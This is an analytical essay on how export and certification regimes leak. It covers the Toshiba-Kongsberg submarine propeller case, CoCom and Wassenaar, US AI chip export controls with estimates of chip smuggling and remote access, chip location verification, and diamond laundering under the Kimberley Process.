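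Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter for years. Researchers at Norway's defence research establishment thought their noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, it would fall to a twentieth of its original level in about 13 years, the same reduction that some American politicians attributed to the machines alone. The decline was probably less regular. American navy specialists had predicted a much quieter submarine for 1976, but it did not appear. However, the Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, several years before the first Toshiba machine reached Leningrad, was quieter than the US Navy had expected.

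Espionage may also explain the quieter submarines. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, ran a spy ring that sold naval secrets to the Soviet Union for 17 years. Navy secretary John Lehman held Walker largely responsible for the quieter submarines, while defence secretary Caspar Weinberger blamed the machines. The two explanations are compatible. In Wrubel's account, the Soviet Union sought better machine tools because Walker had revealed how easily the Americans could track its submarines by their propellers.

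Toshiba had reasons to play down the sale. A law firm hired by the company found that Toshiba engineers working in the Soviet Union in 1983 had seen propeller-milling machines from a French manufacturer, Forest Line, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba*. An American official replied that the French machines had already been there, but the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in".

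This argument from timing is weaker than it sounds. The Soviet Union introduced three new classes of nuclear attack submarine in 1984 and 1985, just after the machines arrived. These boats had new hulls, coatings and power plants, so designers must have begun work on them well before 1983. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the navy, said that the Soviet advances were mostly neither stolen nor bought, but he made exceptions for acoustics and production technology, which includes milling machines.

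A submarine's machinery, propeller and movement through the water all make noise. Wicken infers from the remarks of Norway's defence chief that machinery was the main source of noise on nuclear submarines, which would make propellers secondary. But propellers matter more once the machinery is quieter. In 1984 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, told Congress that the navy had to concentrate on low-frequency sounds, including those of the propeller blades, to find the Victor III.

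Norwegian officials and the director of the defence research establishment gave the most convincing assessment. Soviet scientists already knew what a quiet propeller should look like, and skilled workers could finish one by hand, as American shipyards still largely did. But hand finishing was slow, and the Soviet Union had about 300 submarines, so the machines helped it produce good propellers in quantity sooner than it otherwise could have. This was a real military loss, though far smaller than the one described in Congress.

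Wicken also points out that the Pentagon office responsible for technology security was promoting the larger figures. The office was trying to defend strict export controls against an increasingly hostile Congress, and the case was ideal for that purpose.

### What the Norwegian police found

The investigation spread beyond Leningrad. In October 1987 the Norwegian police published a report on 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974, and concluded that 112 of the sales had broken CoCom's rules. Most of the controllers had gone through other member states, after Kongsberg sold them to European machine builders that attached them to their own equipment and exported it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*, added that two systems had gone to China and that the police had passed on evidence about possible violations by American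 companies.

The figure of 112 needs explaining. Kongsberg sold 32 of the 141 controllers before 1976, while CoCom members had still not settled whether the rules covered computerised controllers, and the police thought the company could not be blamed for these. Another 55 could control three axes. Governments usually allowed such sales if the exporter asked, but Kongsberg had not asked. Wicken counts only 17 controllers that gave the Soviet Union technology beyond what CoCom would normally have accepted. Four of those went to Leningrad with the Toshiba machines, ten were for five-axis machines made by Forest Line, and three went to a manufacturer of energy equipment in Volgodonsk.

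Confusion among governments was a large part of the trouble, because each could regard the export as another's responsibility. Under CoCom's import certificate system, the importing country's government confirmed that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its permission. Norway did not ask for certificates when Kongsberg sold controllers to its French partner, even after a CoCom meeting in 1976 made clear that it should. France had not referred the finished machines to CoCom because it disagreed with the Americans and the British that the embargo covered them.

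Kongsberg's motives fit the theory of free-riding. Its computer division had rarely made a profit and was close to collapse when it signed the Toshiba contract. The division specialised in controllers for complicated machines, which it could not sell in the East, and it had to compete with much larger companies to sell controllers for simple ones. Many European engineers and businesspeople also believed that the rules existed to protect American industry. A firm in that position bore a heavy cost for a benefit that the whole alliance shared, under a rule that it did not consider legitimate.

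Norway and Japan were full members of CoCom and supported its purpose, but their officials relied on what exporters told them. In practice, the buyers in Leningrad could get equipment from these countries as they could from a non-participating state, except that the exporter had to describe it falsely on a form. Toshiba did not have to route its sale through a third country to hide the destination. A count of participating states would not have revealed this weakness.

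### Neutral states and American re-export rules

Other sales did use third countries. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria were neutral and did not belong to CoCom, but they had advanced industries and traded freely with its members. Wrubel describes them as important routes for diverting listed goods to the bloc and as direct suppliers of some of those goods. They had more to lose than CoCom's members by cutting off this trade, which made up 10% to 25% of all trade for some neutral countries.

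The United States used its own technology to extend CoCom's controls to neutral states. A company abroad needed permission from the US Department of Commerce to re-export many American products, and sometimes foreign products with American parts. A rule proposed in 1986 exempted goods sent to Western countries if controlled American parts made up 20% or less of the product. Washington also offered easier licensing to neutral states that tightened their own controls. A neutral government could thus stay formally independent of CoCom while its companies followed many of the same rules to keep buying American components.

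No other CoCom member used this form of pressure, and it caused resentment even among allies. Some Europeans called it technological imperialism, and several governments believed it infringed their sovereignty. They also suspected that slow American decisions on their requests gave American companies a commercial advantage.

American re-export rules apply only where American technology is present. The Leningrad machines were Japanese and their controllers were Norwegian, so American law did not cover the sale. American controls on AI chips since 2022 similarly depend on foreign reliance on American technology. Under a hardware mandate, a participating state can impose conditions on outsiders only until they can build the whole device without its parts.

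The controls were also expensive for the United States, which enforced them most strictly. In the late 1980s, the American list had 214 categories of goods, of which only 124 matched CoCom's list. In the other 90, American companies needed licences for goods that their competitors in allied countries might be free to sell.

Despite these efforts, the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology. The CIA described the Soviet programme in a September 1985 report. It estimated, according to Wrubel, that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects were benefiting from Western technology in the 1980s. One branch of the programme, under the state's Military Industrial Commission, collected single examples of Western equipment and blueprints so that Soviet designers could improve their weapons. The other, run by the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services, acquired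 manufacturing and test equipment for the production lines of weapons factories. The propeller machines were the kind of equipment this second branch sought.

The number of projects that benefited does not show how much Western help sped them up, and an agency that wanted tighter controls had an interest in a high figure. The number also does not prove that CoCom failed. An influential 1976 Pentagon advisory report had acknowledged that controls could not stop technology from spreading for long. Their purpose was to keep the United States some years ahead, and even a leaky embargo can do that by making each acquisition slow, expensive and uncertain. Such delay would matter more for AI accelerators, which are dangerous mainly in large numbers, than for synthesisers.

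### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. They kept their existing restrictions while they negotiated a successor. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they reached agreement on it in December 1995. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement on Export Controls for Conventional Arms and Dual-Use Goods and Technologies, adopted its founding document in July 1996.

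The Wassenaar Arrangement is larger and looser than CoCom. A CoCom member could veto another's sale, but each Wassenaar government decides for itself which exports to allow. Members exchange information about arms and dual-use transfers and agree on common control lists, which each applies through its own laws. The 42 participants include Russia and several of its former allies, as well as Sweden, Switzerland and Austria, which had stayed outside CoCom. China is not a member.

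Members can no longer veto individual sales, but changes to the lists still require consensus. Russia has blocked several additions since its war with Ukraine began, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that a growing number of states and the EU responded by adopting controls outside the arrangement. WorldECR reported in *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) that American and European officials had discussed either excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one".

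Russia was still a participant when the members met in Vienna in December 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes modest technical changes. The members revised the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair did not mention any change for chipmaking equipment or advanced computing.

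The EU went further in September 2026, when the European Commission added certain advanced computing chips and equipment for making and testing semiconductors to its control list, according to *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The update combined 2025 decisions by Wassenaar and two other export-control groups with additional commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar.

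Wassenaar's members are due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, and a new list entry will still need the consent of all of them. The same difficulty could arise with the specification that proof-checking devices enforce. A list of dangerous DNA sequences needs frequent revision, and so would a rule about which AI training runs to permit. If every state had to approve each change, a hostile or indifferent member could keep the specification out of date while formally remaining in the regime. Willing states could adopt stricter versions, as they have done with export controls, but the devices would then follow different rules in different countries.

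## US export controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful AI chips to China. It imposed this requirement under its own law instead of waiting for consensus among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The chips contain no proof-checking mechanism, so the controls rely on licences, customs officers and the honesty of buyers. A hardware mandate would depend on the same chipmakers and many of the same transit countries. Enough chips have reached China despite the controls that several groups have tried to measure the leakage.

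### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, decides which chips need an export licence and for which destinations. Its rules apply to American products and to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The rules are strictest for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a BIS licence.

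Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its technical performance, and Nvidia, the leading designer, has repeatedly made chips for China that fall just below the limits. The 2022 limits covered only chips with both high arithmetic speed and high network bandwidth. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia responded by making versions of its A100 and H100 chips with the same speed but lower bandwidth, and sold China about 237,000 of these A800s and H800s in a year. BIS restricted those chips in October 2023.

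Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the arithmetic power of its best chip at the time but plenty of memory bandwidth, so it was good at running models and less useful for training them. China bought about 1.5 million before BIS also restricted the H20 in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited imports itself. A hardware mandate that applied only above some level of performance would give manufacturers the same reason to design chips that fall below it.

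### From the chip designer to the data centre

An Nvidia chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it in California, and a factory in Taiwan usually makes it. A server manufacturer such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) builds it into a machine with several other chips. The server may then go to a distributor, a reseller and finally the company that runs it. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. American police also find it harder to notice or stop a diversion when the goods are made abroad.

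The chain of custody usually breaks after the first lawful import into a third country. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress explained in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the designer knows its own customer and the server manufacturer knows the distributor, but BIS has no reliable way to find out where a chip goes after the initial export. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, computing governance researcher Erich Grunewald described the usual pattern, in which a company in Malaysia or a similar country imports the chips legally, re-exports them to China and then often disappears.

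Selling US-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so sellers there have little reason to hide, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an April study of the scale of smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It also estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

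### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023 and used a front company that claimed to be the final customer.

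Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three.

The plea settles Sun's guilt, but it does not prove the case against the other two or establish how many servers reached China. The indictment is less definite about that quantity than the headline figure suggests. It alleges that $510 million worth of servers shipped in April and May 2025 reached China, and more generally that most of the front company's orders went there.

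Prosecutors also allege that Sun helped to set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. If so, the officer saw roughly the right number of boxes. A check that authenticated each chip with a cryptographic key would have been much harder to defeat.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is the largest known between trade records and the chips in Malaysian data centres. The uncounted chips may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not check.

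American officials began investigating in 2024. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June, the same month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after leaks about personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, cites reports that Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS.

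The official reason for the listing is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the firm finds the missing 50,000 chips, the estimates below will need to be lowered.

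### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counted about 157,000 chips that prosecutors and journalists allege smugglers had diverted by the end of 2025. Together, these chips have the computing capacity of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 of these H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so nearly 90% of the total comes from two cases that no court had decided when Epoch published. By contrast, the figure of 1,776 H100s in the smaller Hao Global case comes from a plea deal.

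The total could be too high, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It could also be far too low, because it includes only detected smuggling. To adjust for both, Epoch first discounts the allegations, counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers and allowing for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips went to China. It then divides the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that investigators and reporters have detected, which has a median of about 25%.

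That share matters more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose investigators had confirmed that 150,000 units reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch bases its median estimate partly on studies of other offences, which put detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate for chips than for drug smuggling because a company that gets caught once leaves records of its earlier sales. Epoch gives the range inconsistently, as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. On the diversion evidence alone, its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

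Epoch made a second estimate from the resale market inside China. It multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each sold, which it put at roughly 200 to 12,000 a year. It used a higher ceiling for the period when the H20 was restricted. The Financial Times had reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch then raised the result to allow for buyers who bypass vendors. This method gives a median of 700,000 and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

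Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's, not counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. The combined interval is narrower than either original because Epoch averaged the two sets of simulations. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the two estimates' errors were independent, but five cases appear in both, and the Financial Times may have been describing some of the same Supermicro servers as the indictment.

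### Comparing the estimates

Two other groups have published estimates. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to that, for a total of 452,000, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Much of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch's estimates comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers chose. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth around two and a half H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. ChinaTalk also counted CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch converts it to 103,000 because it believes many of those chips were older A100s.

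The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from CNAS, and Epoch based its resale model on CNAS's. All three also extrapolate from mostly the same news reports. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public, and that case alone raised it by 30%.

Trade records provide more direct evidence, but searches of them have found very little so far. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5% of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. Either the large shipments travel under descriptions that such searches miss, or they take other routes.

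### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle a chip that it can rent. Until November 2026 American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use controlled chips in foreign data centres, provided they passed checks against sanctions lists and restrictions on military and similar uses. ChinaTalk estimates that this remote access gave China more computing capacity than any other source:

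| Source of China's computing capacity | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for remote access is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk built it from reports of individual data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for unreported ones. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

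ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies could use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader replied that the delay should not matter much, because training needs very fast connections between the chips inside a data centre, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. The reader thought China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

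### The rule of November 2026

The United States closed much of this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media are exempt.

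Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

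The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Operators that start renting to Chinese companies above the limit need a licence, even if they bought their chips for another purpose. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Foreign manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into their own products, because it applies to products with any share of American content, unlike the re-export rules of the CoCom period, which set a minimum share.

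Enforcement still depends on what exporters and operators find out about their customers, because the chips do not verify who is using them. A subsidiary can conceal its parent, and a company that rents from several unconnected data centres might stay below the limit at each one.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS considers these five countries to have a high risk of diversion. C4ADS traced some shipments through India, which is not on the list, so smugglers might change their route. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

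BIS also announced that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It listed possible consequences, including restrictions on imports from them, tighter licensing of chips and a lower status in the American export-control system. These threats work like a trade restriction on non-parties, except that one government makes them without waiting for an agreement. The United States can do this because countries that want to host large data centres have few other places to buy the best chips. Malaysia and Singapore have a good reason to cooperate, but the threat will weaken if Chinese manufacturers can offer them comparable chips.

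The rule's future is uncertain. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to object, particularly to the limit and the way BIS adds data centres together. BIS has already abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that it issued in January 2025. It announced four months later that it would not enforce that system, and the November rule formally repealed it.

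### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Several proposals would make the chip itself help with enforcement. The most popular method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal. Suppose the owner of a chip claims that it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore. A trusted "landmark" server in Singapore sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t and the speed of light is c, the distance d between the server and the chip must satisfy:

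d ≤ c × t / 2

If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of Singapore. A signal would need at least 17 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen, in southern China, and back, a distance of about 2,600 kilometres each way. Real networks are slower, so the actual estimate is less precise. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to identify a building.

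A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one is inconclusive because network congestion may have delayed it. The method also assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip, and it cannot locate a chip that is not connected to a network. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using a suspicious result to trigger a video or on-site inspection.

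Location verification would cost relatively little. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment.

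In October 2026, CSET compared five ways to detect diverted chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. It found that only physical inspection and signal timing currently met its four requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, calculating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario.

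This result ranks the two methods but does not predict how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the extra costs might deter some smugglers, but that the size of this effect was "unknowable". Feldgoise also said that signal timing has serious limitations. CSET therefore recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement. Neither method helps with remote access, because customers can rent a chip and use it remotely while it stays where its owner says it is.

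### Industry's objections

Nvidia has argued that its chips should have no backdoors and no "kill switches" that would let someone disable them remotely. It worries that foreign customers will not trust a chip that reports its location to the American government. The Chinese government has encouraged this worry. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups told Congress that tracking requirements would be burdensome and called for a feasibility study first. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, thinks that tracking is not yet viable and could do more harm than good.

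Some critics' objection that a major change to a chip's architecture takes two or three years looks weak, because James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute found from Nvidia's documents that its processors already contain the necessary key. Nvidia now plans to require location verification from cloud companies outside the United States, although Voltgrid News reports that it has not given a start date.

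The objection about trust is more serious for a hardware mandate than for a location check based on signal timing, which does not read a customer's data or switch anything off. A proof-checking device would refuse to perform some actions, so it would contain the kind of control that Nvidia tells its customers its chips lack. Foreign buyers who are uneasy about a location check would have much more reason to avoid such a device if a competitor offered one without that control.

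### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for exported chips, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. As of early December 2026, it is not law. Congress is negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the defence bill's final text that month. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence bill.

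In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version of the Act, which would give the Commerce Department a year, instead of 180 days, to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose signal timing, but it could also require only "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can prepare for them, as the alleged dummy servers illustrate. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, since Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

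The bill would not require chips to have a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill should be read as requiring either. The clause answers Nvidia's objection, but it also means that a smuggled chip would work as well in China as anywhere else. Companies would have to tell BIS when a check failed, and BIS could then investigate the seller.

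### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

ChinaTalk's figures can be used to argue that smuggling and remote access undermine the export controls. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips together give China about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling and remote access add another 1.5 million, roughly doubling the total. ChinaTalk concludes that remote access makes controls on the rented chips effectively "impotent". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others go further and argue that tighter controls would only push China to become self-sufficient sooner.

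But China still has access to only about an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the same figures. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia will not service large clusters of them. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay this premium, or rent capacity in Malaysia, if they could get the computing power they needed at home.

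Rhodium Group estimated that the United States would have twelve times China's computing capacity in 2027, instead of six times, if it effectively stopped smuggling and unlicensed remote access and withdrew the licences it has granted for H200 sales. By 2030, under the same strict enforcement, the lead could be anywhere from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production. The controls therefore delay China's progress, but enforcement will matter less if China makes enough good chips of its own.

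The H200 licences could weaken the controls as much as smuggling has, if Beijing also approves the shipments. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so this stockpile would add nearly as much capacity as Epoch thinks smugglers delivered in two years.

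On this evidence, the controls slow China down without stopping it. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep a lead, but it would not be enough for a mandate meant to ensure that nobody trains a dangerous model on uncertified chips. Tavenner compares the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 to the contents of one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. Many went to separate buyers in lots of a few hundred, which makes them harder to combine for one large training run, but Grunewald has also described single shipments of 10,000 that went straight into a data centre.

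## The Kimberley Process and the laundering of origin

Since January 2003 most governments have let rough diamonds cross their borders only with an official certificate. The scheme, called the Kimberley Process, aims to stop rebel armies from paying for wars with diamonds, as they did in Angola and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. It resembles a certified-hardware regime more closely than export controls do, because a certificate accompanies the goods and members may not trade them with non-members. Nearly every country important to the diamond trade joined, but smuggled stones still receive genuine certificates.

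### A certificate for each shipment

The founding text of the Kimberley Process is an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002). Before export, a government authority checks the diamonds, seals them in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate that gives their weight and value. The importing country checks the seal and the certificate, then confirms receipt. To make its certificates hard to alter, the EU prints them on watermarked paper with ultraviolet fibres, using ink that reacts to bleach.

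The link between the certificate and the stones is much weaker. A shipment consists of one or more parcels, and the founding text defines a parcel as diamonds packed together that "are not individualised". The certificate has to name the country of origin only if all the stones in a parcel come from the same country. Dealers like to sort stones by size and quality rather than by origin, so the scheme allows parcels of mixed origin.

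Participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participating states. This restriction brought states in, because a producer that stayed out would have lost access to Belgium, the centre of the trade, and the United States, the largest market. Within two years, participants accounted for more than 99.8% of world production, according to a report to the UN by the Kimberley Process (2004).

Members also publish production figures twice a year and trade figures every quarter, so that others can notice a country exporting more than it could have mined or imported. The early figures were poor. Five countries sent data that could not be entered into the database, and Russia's data were still classified. IMPACT (2005) added that most members, but not Canada or the United States, took their trade figures from the certificates.

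Decisions require consensus, and members can send a review mission to a country only if it agrees.

### How a smuggled stone gets a certificate

*A blunt tool for a delicate task* (Beevor, 2024) describes the usual route for smuggling diamonds out of parts of the Central African Republic where rebels tax the trade. A smuggler takes a stone to Cameroon and then to a trading hub, typically Dubai. A dealer there slips it into a mixed parcel with stones that arrived legally. When the dealer exports the parcel, the authorities issue a new certificate for all of it, and that certificate does not show where the smuggled stone was mined.

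Laundering works because a certificate covers only one journey. A dealer who mixes a smuggled stone with legal ones does not have to pass on the certificates the legal stones arrived with, so the next buyer cannot tell that the smuggled stone never had one. In 2003 members traded about 450 million carats among themselves but mined only 147 million, so an average stone crossed a border about three times and could lose its record of origin at each stop. A smuggler can also have the stone cut and polished, most often in India, after which the scheme no longer applies to it.

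In May 2014 Belgian officials seized diamonds that had arrived in Antwerp from Dubai with Kimberley certificates. The buyer was Kardiam, the Belgian branch of Badica, a Central African trading company. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic* (2014) reported that specialists who studied photographs of the stones thought they very probably came from that country, which the Kimberley Process had suspended a year earlier.

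Emirati officials traced one exporter's stones to ten imports: five from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three from Lebanon and one each from South Africa and Mauritius. None was from the Central African Republic. Congolese officials suggested that someone had smuggled the suspect stones into Dubai and swapped them for inferior ones of the same weight, which would have kept the records in balance. Kardiam denied involvement in smuggling, but the UN imposed sanctions on it and Badica in 2015.

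### The Republic of the Congo's impossible exports

Comparing statistics had its clearest success in 2004. The Republic of the Congo, a small neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was exporting 5.2 million carats a year. Balint-Kurti (2004) reported in *Congo Suspended From World* that investigators put these exports at about 100 times the country's estimated production. Exporters declared gem-quality stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, while rough stones averaged $75.90 on the market. The government could not explain where the diamonds came from, and the scheme removed the country on 9 July. Congolese officials denied the allegations and called the decision arbitrary.

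The Congo should probably never have been a member of the Kimberley Process. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped establish the scheme, pointed out that applicants only had to have suitable rules on paper. Nobody checked whether officials enforced them. The Congo could therefore issue genuine certificates, which made it more useful to smugglers than a country outside the scheme.

Expulsion had some effect. Official exports from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the likely source of many of the smuggled stones, rose by $20 million a month that summer as members tightened controls in the region. But Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs had recorded $156 million in rough diamonds from the Republic of the Congo. Lebanon was also outside the scheme by then, and trade between two non-participants is legal. The Republic of the Congo later rejoined the scheme after persuading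 the other members that it had tightened its controls, according to Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP*.

A country with large mines would have been much harder to catch. The Democratic Republic of the Congo exported over 27 million carats in 2003. If its officials had certified 140,000 smuggled carats, exports would have risen by only about 0.5%, well within the errors in the data.

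### Smuggling from the Central African Republic

The Kimberley Process suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013, after a rebel coalition called Séléka overthrew its government. A UN panel estimated that the suspension increased diamond smuggling from the country by 140,000 carats in a little over a year, and valued the extra stones at $24 million.

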